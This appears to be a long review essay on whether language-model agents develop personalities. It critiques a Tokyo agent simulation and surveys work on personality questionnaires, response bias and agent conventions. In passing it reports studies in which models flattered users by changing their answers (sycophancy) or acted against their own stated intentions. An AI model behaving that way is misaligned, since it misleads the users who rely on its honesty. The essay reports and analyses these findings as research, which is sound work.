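| 25 | 100% | 9 |

The hearing-range experiment is the most informative part of the paper because it includes a comparison group. At range 0, the agents kept notes but received no messages.

The clearest result is that agents at range 0 rarely stayed put, while agents that could receive messages from others often did, though less often when the range was very wide. The experimenters set the range in advance, so the order of events is clear, and messages made the agents more likely to stay. However, this is a change in average behaviour that would have occurred even if all ten agents had reacted identically.

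Message range also affected what the agents wrote. Hashtags died out quickly at range 0, lasted longest when messages travelled only a short distance, and seldom appeared when messages reached every agent. Hallucinations became more common as the range grew. At wide ranges the agents covered more topics, but what they wrote on each topic became more alike.

Personality types varied even at range 0, where no agent heard from any other, but more types appeared when agents could receive messages. ENTJ was the most common type at every range, so the main run, in which ISTJ narrowly came first, was not quite typical.

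Even without messages, the agents differed in their numbers, their positions and the random wording of their notes, and these differences were enough to produce several types. The team's claim that the differences arose through interaction "rather than a sensitivity to initial conditions" is therefore too strong. Interaction seems to have added to differences that would have appeared anyway.

ENTJ's lead at range 0 also suggests a simpler explanation for Agents 3 and 7. This model may tend to end up as ENTJ after writing notes to itself for a hundred steps, and the two agents may have got that result because they had so little contact with other agents. The agents with more contact would then be the ones that moved away from ENTJ. This is a guess, based on ten agents and a pattern noticed only afterwards, but the team could check it by comparing the types of isolated and clustered agents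 across all its runs.

The size of the effect on types is uncertain because the paper gives pie charts for each range but no statistical test of the difference. A count of types is also a crude measure. If each chart covers all ten runs, one unusual result among a hundred agents adds a type. Comparing the spread of the underlying scores at each range would use far more of the data and avoid the problem of letters that flip when scores are near the middle.

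### How many types would chance produce?

Five types among ten agents may sound like a lot. To get a sense of scale, suppose that each agent tossed a fair coin for each of its four letters. Every type would then have a probability of 1/16. The chance that none of the ten agents gets a particular type is (15/16)¹⁰, or about 52%, so the expected number of different types is

16 × (1 − (15/16)¹⁰) ≈ 7.6.

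The simulation produced five, so random letters would usually have given more variety than the agents did.

One can bring the comparison closer to the data. Since all the agents ended with a J, only three letters varied, which leaves eight possible types. Three fair coins give an average of

8 × (1 − (7/8)¹⁰) ≈ 5.9

types, and five or fewer come up about a third of the time. If the coins are also weighted to match the final letters (50% E, 70% S and 80% T), the average falls to 4.9. Some of that agreement is built in, because the weights come from the same ten results. Still, once one knows how often each letter occurred, the number of types adds almost nothing.

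This does not mean that the agents answered at random. Eight of them gave identical answers to 93 questions at step 0. Eight people answering by coin toss would all agree on any one question only once in 128 times. In Pan and Zeng's method, the program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" and records the more probable answer, without a random draw. If the Tokyo team followed this method exactly, an agent with the same prompt would give the same answers every time.

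The coin tosses are therefore only a rough yardstick. If memories had no influence on the answers, the expected result would be one or two types, as at step 0, and five would be a clear increase. But memories can influence answers in ways that have little to do with character. Two notes that describe the same events in different words, or list the same points in a different order, might still lead the model to answer a few questions differently. A more useful baseline is the number of types that such irrelevant differences would produce. The team did not measure that number, which could be anywhere from one to seven or eight.

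### The missing controls

To find that baseline, the experimenter could repeat the test while changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the agent's number or the order of the two options, and check whether the agent's type stays the same. Repeating the test unchanged would reveal nothing if the program always records the likelier answer, because the same agent would then give the same answers every time.

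The order of the options matters a good deal for Llama 2. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, gave a version of the Myers-Briggs test to a range of language models and shuffled the options each time. They measured the agreement between one test and the next with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

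A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Llama 2 scored 0.17 when the options were labelled with letters, as in the Tokyo questions. For a model that picks each option half the time, that score means giving the same answer to 58% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance. Labelling the options with numbers instead raised Llama 2's kappa to 0.31, which is still low.

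Averaging over repeated shuffled tests makes the results more stable. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B needed 20 to 30 such tests before its results settled down, and they used 30 for every model. The Tokyo team reports one result per agent at each date. Running 30 tests for each of ten agents at two dates would make 600 tests. At about a minute each, the time Zhang and colleagues' tests took, they would need around ten hours of computing, not much more than the six hours the simulation took. If an agent came out as an extravert in 28 of 30 shuffled tests and its neighbour in 3, the difference between them would be hard to dismiss. If both came out as extraverts about half the time, whether a single test labelled either one an extravert or an introvert would be a matter of chance.

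Swapping two agents' notes would help here, as it would with the UEC agents. If Agent 1, an ISTJ, were given the final note of Agent 3, an ENTJ, and still came out as an ISTJ, its number or position would be a more likely cause of its type than its notes, as it was for Agent 9 at the start.

The November 2026 paper *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* reports an experiment of this kind in a larger simulation with different models. The researchers swapped two agents' memories and conversation states and restarted the simulation. Each agent's later behaviour followed the memories and conversation state it had been given. The result makes it likely that the Tokyo agents' differences also lay in their notes, though it can't show what in the notes mattered.

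Even the hearing-range experiment doesn't separate the effect of interaction from the effect of reading new text, which might be enough on its own to make the agents' notes diverge. An experimenter could test this by replaying messages recorded in an earlier run to agents that can't be heard, so that they read as much as the others but never get a reply. If these agents developed just as many types, the cause would be the varied reading material, and interaction would be unnecessary.

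### Community first

The team had a theoretical reason to expect interaction to matter. The idea of "community first" comes from a lecture Ikegami gave in 2023 on the evolution of individuality. In this idea, similar individuals gather and become different because they live together, whereas people usually assume that different individuals exist first and then form a community. On this view, writing a biography for every agent before a simulation begins assumes the differences that need explaining.

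Social insects make the idea plausible. *Evolution of Collective AI* (2024) points out that ants and bees develop different roles through simple interactions, without highly complex individuals. The fullest statement of the theory came later from Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026), in *Community First Theory*, who tested it on *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism that swims. They filmed seven small chambers, in each of which one founding cell divided until there were eight genetically identical ones. For each cell they asked how well its own past movement predicted its next movement, and how much of that prediction overlapped with information from the other cells:

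NTIC = I(Xₜ₊₁; Xₜ) − I(Xₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Zₜ).

NTIC stands for non-trivial information closure. *X* measures how vigorously the cell is moving, and *Z* is the average for the other cells. The first term is the number of bits of information that the cell's present movement gives about its next movement. The second is the same quantity when *Z* is already known. In the middle of a cell's life, the first term averaged 0.94 bits and the difference between the terms was only about 0.03, so by then knowing about the other cells hardly changed how much a cell's own past revealed about its future.

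Shortly after division, 97% of the cells had a clearly positive NTIC, which the researchers call being coupled to the group. By mid-life, only 38% did. Another 27% still shared information with the others, but their NTIC was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers regard these cells as individuals formed within the community. Their style of movement also differed more from their parents', with a difference score of 0.28, compared with 0.17 for the coupled cells.

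The statistical support for that last result is modest. The comparison between those two groups gave a p-value of 0.041, but the comparison across all three kinds of cell gave 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. The experiment also has no equivalent of range 0, because no cells grew up alone. Newly divided cells all move slowly at first and then speed up, so they could appear coupled without influencing one another. *Community First Theory* acknowledges that the evidence comes from only one species, seven small communities and one measure of behaviour. It proposes groups of language-model agents as a good next test, since researchers can read each agent's whole history.

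The Tokyo group had by then run a second simulation with such agents, described in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). They placed twenty copies of GPT-4o around a bar that becomes uncomfortable when twelve or more are inside. The agents again had no task, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. As before, the messages converged and the memories stayed distinct, so the contrast isn't limited to Llama 2. The messages fell into three groups, written on the way to the bar, while waiting outside, and inside it. The same agent wrote all three kinds at different times. Takata and colleagues attribute this to changing situations and not to fixed roles.

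Agent 18 looked more consistent. When the bar filled up, it repeatedly left to make room for others and announced that it was doing so. A lasting habit like this comes closer to a personality-like pattern than a change of letters on a personality questionnaire, because it shows in behavior and sets the agent apart. Takata and colleagues describe it as an altruistic role that emerged from interaction. They ran the simulation ten times but report only this one altruist, and they don't test whether Agent 18 would have behaved the same way without the others' messages. A chance remark about making room, preserved in its memory, could also have produced the habit.

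Takata and colleagues credit hashtags with holding the group together, but agents began leaving the bar less often several steps before the first hashtag appeared. Something else must have started the drop, perhaps the same friendly mood in the messages that later produced "#positivity".

The ten Llama agents' results fit a weaker form of the theory than the one Ikegami proposes. Messages changed how often the agents stayed put and probably increased the variety of their test results. But several types also appeared among agents that had never received a message, so differences could arise without a community in this simulation.

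## What personality tests measure in a language model

Psychologists wrote personality questionnaires for people and spent decades checking how well people's answers measure personality. A language model can fill in the same questionnaire, as the Tokyo agents did, but its scores may not mean the same thing. Several teams have now repeated these checks on models, and their results affect how far the tests in the two Japanese studies can be trusted.

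### How a model takes a questionnaire

Respondents to a Big Five questionnaire rate statements, called items, from 1 to 5, and their score for a trait is the average of their ratings on the items about it. Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 6. For example, someone who gives "I worry about things" a 4 and "I keep my cool" a 2 gets 4 on both items, and a neuroticism score of 4.

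Experimenters can let the model write its answer. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) presented the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory one at a time and repeated any question that didn't get a valid number. They ran the whole test 20 times on each model and averaged the scores. Changing the temperature altered the spread of the results but had little effect on the averages.

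In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), a team from Cambridge and Google DeepMind, eliminated chance variation in the answers by recording the rating to which a model assigned the highest probability, much as Pan and Zeng did with two options. They gave each item its own prompt so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

### Grades and types

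Psychologists generally prefer graded scores to Myers-Briggs types, whose letters can flip when a score is near the middle of a scale. A short calculation shows how often this would happen. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that the cut-off is at the median, and that the scores from two sittings correlate at *r*. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one rises as the other falls.) The probability that a person gets the same letter twice is then

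P(same letter) = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

If each scale has a retest correlation of 0.9, which is very good for a questionnaire, the probability of getting the same letter twice on one scale is 86%. A type has four letters, so if the scales are independent, the chance of getting the same type twice is 0.86⁴, or about 54%. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 40%. About half the people who retake such a test could therefore get a different type without having changed.

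A cut-off also loses information. Under the same assumptions, splitting a scale in half weakens its correlation with anything else by about a fifth. Another advantage of the Big Five is that its structure has been fairly consistent across countries, according to *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, although the words people use for some traits differ between cultures.

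### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. One kind of consistency is agreement between repeated tests. Another is agreement between the items, since people who say they are talkative should also tend to say they enjoy parties. The usual measure of this internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items that vary equally, with an average correlation of *r̄* between pairs of items,

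α = *k* *r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*).

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81. Sixty items with an average correlation of 0.1 give 0.87, so a long questionnaire can look reliable even when its items are only weakly related.

Alpha also requires many respondents who differ, and a language model is a single respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore asked each model to answer in the role of many different people. They combined 50 short self-descriptions, with details such as a favourite holiday or a hobby, with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of wording the scale. This made 1,250 versions of the test. With 419 items from two personality questionnaires and eleven related tests, each model gave 523,750 answers.

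A reliable test may still measure the wrong thing, so the team checked its validity in three ways. First, two different questionnaires should give matching scores for the same trait. Second, extraversion scores on one should match extraversion scores on the other much better than they match agreeableness scores. Third, scores should relate to other qualities as they do in people; for example, more agreeable respondents should report less aggression.

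| Model | Training | Correlation between two tests of the same trait | Lead over correlations between different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | base | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.51 |

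The base models the team tested, which had only learned to continue text, all failed. Among the instruction-tuned models, which had further training in following requests, the larger ones did better. Five of the 18 models reached the team's target, a lead of at least 0.40 in the last column. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, and its abstract claimed reliable and valid measurements only for some models "under specific prompting configurations".

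The Tokyo team used Llama 2-Chat 7B. Its answers to two Big Five tests were consistent enough, but the tests separated the traits poorly, even with 344 items in total. A 93-question Myers-Briggs test is unlikely to do much better.

*Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) objects to using one model in many roles as a substitute for a population. The objection is a good one if the aim is to describe the model itself. The correlations show that when a self-description raises one answer, related answers rise too. This is evidence that the model can play characters coherently, but it doesn't show whether the model has a character of its own.

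The method suits agents in a simulation fairly well, because an agent's memory note can influence its answers in much the same way as a short biography. But Serapio-García and colleagues validated the test on biographies, and a note about a treasure hunt that an agent has rewritten a hundred times may affect the answers differently.

### How far a prompt can move the scores

After finding that some models could be tested, the team tried to change their scores with prompts describing different characters. The descriptions drew on 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", at nine strengths from extremely low to extremely high. On a scale from 1 to 5, where the largest possible shift is 4 points, Flan-PaLM 540B's scores shifted by an average of 3.67 between the lowest and highest settings, while Mistral 7B Instruct's shifted by only 0.78.

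Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. When the prompt concerned agreeableness alone, the agreeableness score of the small model Flan-PaLM 8B moved from 2.37 to 4.12. When the prompt also set the other four traits, the score moved only from 2.88 to 3.52.

The largest model in each family then wrote social media posts in character, and a separate program rated the personality in the posts. These ratings correlated with the test scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in people. The comparison makes the models look better than it should, because the prompts for the test and the posts used the same adjectives, so both measures reflected the same instruction. The characters also ranged from extremely silent to extremely talkative, a wider range than among ordinary people, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation.

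Models follow some instructions more readily than others. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova gave six models a one-sentence instruction to show a high or low level of one trait, followed by a 50-item questionnaire. They tested each combination of model, trait and level 100 times, for a total of 6,000 runs. When told to be high in agreeableness, all six models scored between 4.42 and 5.00. When told to be low, they scored between 1.21 and 3.39. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest of these low-agreeableness scores, 3.39, which was still on the agreeable side of the scale.

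Gemma 2 seemed to comply, with a score of 1.33, but it never agreed with the item "Insult people" in 100 runs. An average can therefore hide a consistent exception, in this case for the behavior people would most expect from a disagreeable character.

### The profile that models share

Without an assigned character, models describe themselves in similar and rather flattering terms. The table gives the models' average scores from Sakai and colleagues, along with scores from a large human sample.

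| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

The standard deviation across a model's 20 runs was between 0.11 and 0.39, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 in the human data. Sakai and colleagues treat the models' smaller numbers as a sign of stable personality, but the human figure is the spread between different people. A comparable figure would be the spread in one person's scores after taking the test 20 times, which would also be much smaller than 0.66.

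A German study found the same profile with other models and another language. For Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, the psychologists Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff questioned seven models ten times each and compared them with 70 people. The models and people answered questionnaires and wrote about their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress. The models' self-descriptions were fairly stable and expressed more conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability than the people's.

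Ten human raters who read the 140 texts also gave the models higher scores on every trait, so the profile appears in free writing as well as in questionnaire answers. But the texts were still self-descriptions, and a job applicant who claims to be calm and reliable in a questionnaire will probably claim the same in a cover letter.

The profile probably comes from training. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers varied less on most of the traits. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and polite, so it isn't surprising that chatbots describe themselves that way.

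Some models answer personality tests more consistently over time than others. *Personality testing of large language models* (*Royal Society Open Science*, 2024) examined whether models give the same answers when tested again later. According to Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent, while the results for GPT-4 and Gemini varied.

Language could affect the scores too. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that even in people, openness items fit the five-factor structure less well in some parts of the world. If a model's openness score changed after translation, the questionnaire might be part of the reason.

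### How different are the models?

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between the models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits correlated so strongly with one another (at least 0.92) that they amounted to a single scale. Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the scores do not measure anything equivalent to human personality.

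This does not necessarily contradict the Cambridge results, in which GPT-4o kept the five traits apart. The Cambridge team compared characters played by one model, while Zierahn and colleagues compared different models. A questionnaire may distinguish a shy character from a bold one but not GPT-4o from Llama, if both models have learned to give the same polite answers.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gives more support to the idea that models differ. Nine models took seven psychological tests, five times each in Chinese and in English. The paper reports model-specific profiles, but also a shared tendency towards helpful and self-controlled answers. The two findings are compatible because differences between models can be consistent but small. If one model scores 4.30 on agreeableness every time and another scores 4.35 every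 time, the difference is reproducible but too small to matter much.

### Answers that ignore the question

Consistent answers can also come from a habit that has nothing to do with the content of the items. Some people agree with almost any statement, and some models do too. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated this habit from the trait with a simple model of an answer:

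*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + noise.

Here *x* is the answer, *m* is the midpoint of the scale, and *θ* is the respondent's true level of the trait. The sign *k* is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias *b* is the tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item is about. The trait shifts answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias shifts them in the same direction, so an experimenter can calculate both from the average answer to each kind. Half the difference, ordinary minus reverse-keyed, is the trait's distance from the midpoint, and half the sum, minus the midpoint, is the bias. Two invented models illustrate this on a scale from 1 to 5.

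| Model | Average on ordinary items | Average on reverse-keyed items | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

P and Q would look identical on a questionnaire that contained only ordinary items, even though P has a high level of the trait and Q has an average level but agrees with everything.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five test to 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people. The averages on ordinary and reverse-keyed neuroticism items correlated at −0.82 among people, as expected if people read the items, but at +0.68 among the models. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, depending on the trait, and 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models answered every item with the same number.

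More capable models were less biased, although size made little difference among open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their bias matched the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human level on openness and extraversion.

The same habit of agreeing with items can produce a whole personality profile, because some traits have fewer reverse-keyed items than others. In the 44-item inventory that Sakai and colleagues used, only two of the ten openness items are reverse-keyed, compared with four of the nine agreeableness items. A bias of +1 on every item therefore adds 0.6 to the openness score but only 0.11 to agreeableness. Model Q would score as curious and imaginative even though it is average on every trait.

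However, bias alone can't explain the GPT models' agreeableness scores of about 4.25. By the same calculation, even the largest possible bias on this scale, +2, would add only 0.22 to the midpoint of 3, so their answers do depend on the content of the items. Most likely, models share a real tendency to describe themselves as agreeable and calm, while the differences between them on such tests come mostly from bias.

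Response biases matter for the Japanese studies because emergent personality is a claim about differences between agents. If one agent's notes led it to choose high numbers, or the option labelled "A", more often than another agent, the two would score differently on a questionnaire without differing in character. The Tokyo team's test offered two labelled options, and Llama 2 is sensitive to how options are labelled and ordered.

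### From answers to conduct

Gregory Serapio-García of the Cambridge team told Cambridge Judge Business School that a chatbot can call itself very agreeable and then act aggressively in real tasks, even with the same prompts. Han and colleagues tested how often self-descriptions and conduct come apart, using 12 instruction-tuned models and tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with gains from good cards and losses from bad ones. This measured risk-taking.
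- The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. A change of answer counted as sycophancy, or giving way to please someone.
- The model paired names from different social groups with good or bad qualities, which measured stereotyping.
- The model answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. This showed whether its confidence matched its accuracy and whether the two ratings agreed.

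Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was an exception, with 82% of its links in the human direction. An earlier workshop version, *Tracing Human-like Traits in LLMs* (2025), reached the same overall conclusion.

When a prompt described an agreeable character, the models' agreeableness scores rose strongly, but the models deferred to the user's opinion about as often as before.

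The test may have been unfair, since broad traits predict single actions poorly in people too, with correlations rarely above 0.20. A careful person sometimes gambles, and "I see myself as someone who is cautious" doesn't mention cards. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, much the same team, took up this point in a second study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026). They compared the Big Five with questions about what a person intends to do in a particular situation, based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. For the card game, an item might ask whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully.

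The specific questions predicted conduct much better when the questionnaire and the task were part of the same conversation. Across 11 models, the answers correlated with conduct at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking, about as strongly as in people. The best Big Five traits correlated at only 0.06 or 0.07. Kocielnik and colleagues checked 88 combinations of model, task and trait and found three significant correlations, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and only one of the three had the expected sign.

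For stereotyping, the correlation was negative (−0.59), so models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers. The match between answers and conduct also varied considerably by model. Across all the tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had said it would do.

When the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, the model's answers are still in the prompt when it does the task, and it may continue in a way that fits them. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the two in separate conversations. The link between answers and behavior largely disappeared for sycophancy, but it remained for stereotyping, which seems to come from training, and to some extent for honesty.

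Agents with memories fall between these two cases. An agent doesn't see its old questionnaire answers, but it sees its own note at every step. If the note includes "I keep watch while B explores", the agent may keep doing so for the same reason that a model in a long conversation sticks to what it has already written. An agent's self-description could then predict its behaviour better than an ordinary chatbot's does, as long as the description stays in the note.

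### Assigned traits in a game of cooperation

Sakai and colleagues found that a personality prompt can greatly change how a model behaves. Their models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each model played 100 games of ten rounds against each of five simple programs, including one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and one that copied the model's previous move.

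In one condition, the prompt included the model's own Big Five scores from the earlier questionnaire. All three models cooperated more in this condition, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o even with the program that always defected, which lost them points. GPT-5 had often cooperated until the last round and then defected, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. With the scores in its prompt, it cooperated almost all the time with cooperative opponents but remained less cooperative with the others.

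This result counts against the idea that the scores described how the models already behaved. If GPT-4o had already been playing like someone with an agreeableness score of 4.27, telling it so should have changed little. The prompt may also have affected its play simply by drawing attention to personality. In both cases, the score affected behavior only once it was in the prompt.

The team then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, whatever the opponent did.

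In most settings, the models adjusted their play to their opponents, which Sakai and colleagues take as evidence that they were doing more than matching the prompt to an action. In this setting, however, both models defected even against the program that always cooperated. The word "agreeableness" is also obviously connected to a choice labelled as cooperation. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the connection between an agreeable character and a changed opinion on a moral dilemma was less direct, which may be why a prompt had so little effect there. The studies also used different models and prompt strengths, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

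### The same character in different situations

People's behavior also varies from one situation to another. Whole Trait Theory, developed by the psychologist William Fleeson, treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states, so an extravert is someone whose average sociability is high. The theory attributes variation around that average to goals, beliefs and emotions, so a person who is cheerful at a party and stern in a dispute may still be consistent.

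Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, apply this idea to language models. They gave an agent a high or low level of one trait and had it talk to a neutral agent in four situations: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a burning museum, and a conversation with someone in distress. Another language model rated the agent's personality from each dialogue. Differences between high and low levels were clearer in small talk and the museum task than in the dispute and the conversation with the distressed person.

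The two tasks that called for a decision gave these rates of agreement:

| Trait | Refund dispute, high level | Refund dispute, low level | Museum task, high level | Museum task, low level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

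The situation affected how often agents agreed more than their personality did. Even a harsh, suspicious agent agreed far more often in the museum task than a warm, trusting one did in the refund dispute. Within the dispute, though, agreeable agents conceded over 40% of the refund towards the end, while disagreeable agents conceded less than 10% for most of the dialogue.

The paper does not state how many dialogues each rate is based on, but all the rates are multiples of 10%, so ten is a reasonable guess. In that case, the advantage of agreeable agents in the dispute is two agreements to none, which could easily be luck. The effect of neuroticism in the museum task, nine agreements to three, is harder to attribute to luck, though it is surprising that anxious, moody agents would agree more often.

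Han, Kwon and Gratch conclude that the variation is a coherent adjustment to the situation, not random inconsistency. This is a fair reply to the objection that an agent with a personality should behave the same way everywhere. But any inconsistency could pass for flexibility unless the differences between agents must persist across situations. Suppose observers rate two agents' talkativeness from 1 to 5. Agent A gets 4 at a party and 2 in a dispute, while Agent B gets 5 and 3. Both are less talkative in the dispute, but B is more talkative than A in both situations, as we would expect if talkativeness were a trait.

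If A had scored 4 and 3, and B 5 and 2, which of them scored higher would depend on the situation. That could still be a lasting difference, with B more sensitive to conflict, but only if the same pattern recurred at the next party and the next dispute. Whole Trait Theory therefore makes the testable prediction that an agent's average behaviour, or its pattern across situations, should recur even if its behaviour varies widely.

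Fleeson's theory also attributes the variation to a person's goals and beliefs. For an agent, the corresponding causes would be the model's training and the text in its prompt. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* therefore uses the term "personality expression" for statistical regularities in what a model writes. The term fits an agent whose character changes when its notes are changed.

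### What a test of emergent personality must show

An agent's scores must be stable on retest. Repeating the test with the items shuffled and the agent's notes frozen would show how much the scores vary through noise, and using equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items would remove most of the bias. Testing again later in the simulation would show whether the differences between agents last. The UEC team describes a personality that keeps changing, so an agent's scores need not stay the same. But scores taken ten steps apart should agree better than scores taken a thousand steps apart, and both should agree better than scores from two different agents.

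The scores must also agree across tests. A second Big Five questionnaire would be a start, and a reasonable standard would be for correlations between scores for the same trait to exceed those between different traits by 0.40, as in Serapio-García and colleagues' work. A better second measure would be ratings by people who read what the agents wrote to one another without knowing the agents' scores, since both questionnaires share the weaknesses of self-description. These readers should rate an agent as extraverted if it tested that way.

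Finally, the scores must predict behaviour that the experimenter has not yet seen. After the questionnaire, each agent would face a new situation, such as a stranger asking for food, with its memory in the prompt but not its questionnaire answers. Questions about what the agent intends to do in that kind of situation are more likely to predict its behaviour than broad trait scores are. A difference between agents would count as a trait only if it also appeared in other situations.

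Prediction requires far more agents than the Tokyo team had. With ten agents, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. An experimenter needs 47 agents for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40, which is about the level that Kocielnik and colleagues' specific questions reached in a shared conversation. The same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, the most that broad traits usually reach in people, requires 194 agents. These figures assume that the agents are independent, so a single simulation in which agents read one another's messages would need more.

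## Larger and longer-running groups of agents

The Tokyo simulation had ten agents and ran for 100 steps on a model from 2023. Other researchers have since run controlled experiments with up to 200 agents, and studied social networks where thousands or millions of agents post for weeks or months. The agents in some of these groups became almost interchangeable, while those in others remained different for as long as researchers observed them.

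### Identical agents that settle on one name

In the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form, players try to agree on an arbitrary name. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of identical language-model agents play it, usually 24 at a time with ten letters as the possible names. One interaction goes like this:

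1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the letters in a random order, and a memory of its last five interactions. The memory lists both players' choices, whether they matched, and the points.
3. Each agent chooses a letter.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both memories.

The prompt instructs each agent to maximize its own points and doesn't mention a wider group. Agents get no points for agreement beyond the pair. If all ten letters are equally likely at first, two agents match one time in ten and lose 35 points on average.

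With each of the four models, every agent in the group nevertheless ended up using the same letter. Three of the models reached this point within 15 population rounds, a unit of time that scales with group size. Llama 2 70B, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

Memory made these agents more alike, whereas it seems to have kept the Tokyo agents different from one another. In a version of the game with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents that matched their partner on the first try repeated their letter 99% of the time, and those that failed to match switched 97% of the time. An early lead for one letter therefore grows until the group settles on it. Separate runs could settle on different letters, so the lasting differences were between groups.

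Some letters became the group's convention much more often than others. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 tests, showing no detectable preference. By the third interaction, the average rate of choosing M across the likeliest memories had risen to 56.3%, and M became the favoured convention. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that arises without individual bias.

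A single agent still shows the bias if it is given the right memory. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped throughout that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. So each agent reacted to failure in a lopsided way that a test with an empty memory couldn't detect. The Tokyo agents may have had a similar hidden tendency, since ENTJ was rare at the start but became the most common type even among agents that received no messages.

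The researchers also added agents that always used the rival letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn a convention. The 2% figure came from a group of 48 agents, so one such agent was enough.

### Traits that spread by copying

Agents in the naming game develop a shared habit but not a personality. In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2024) gave each of 30 agents a personality description of about ten words, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals." They used Llama 2 13B to determine whether a person with that personality would cooperate or defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds. Each player got 4 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If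 only one defected, the defector got 5 points and the other player got none.

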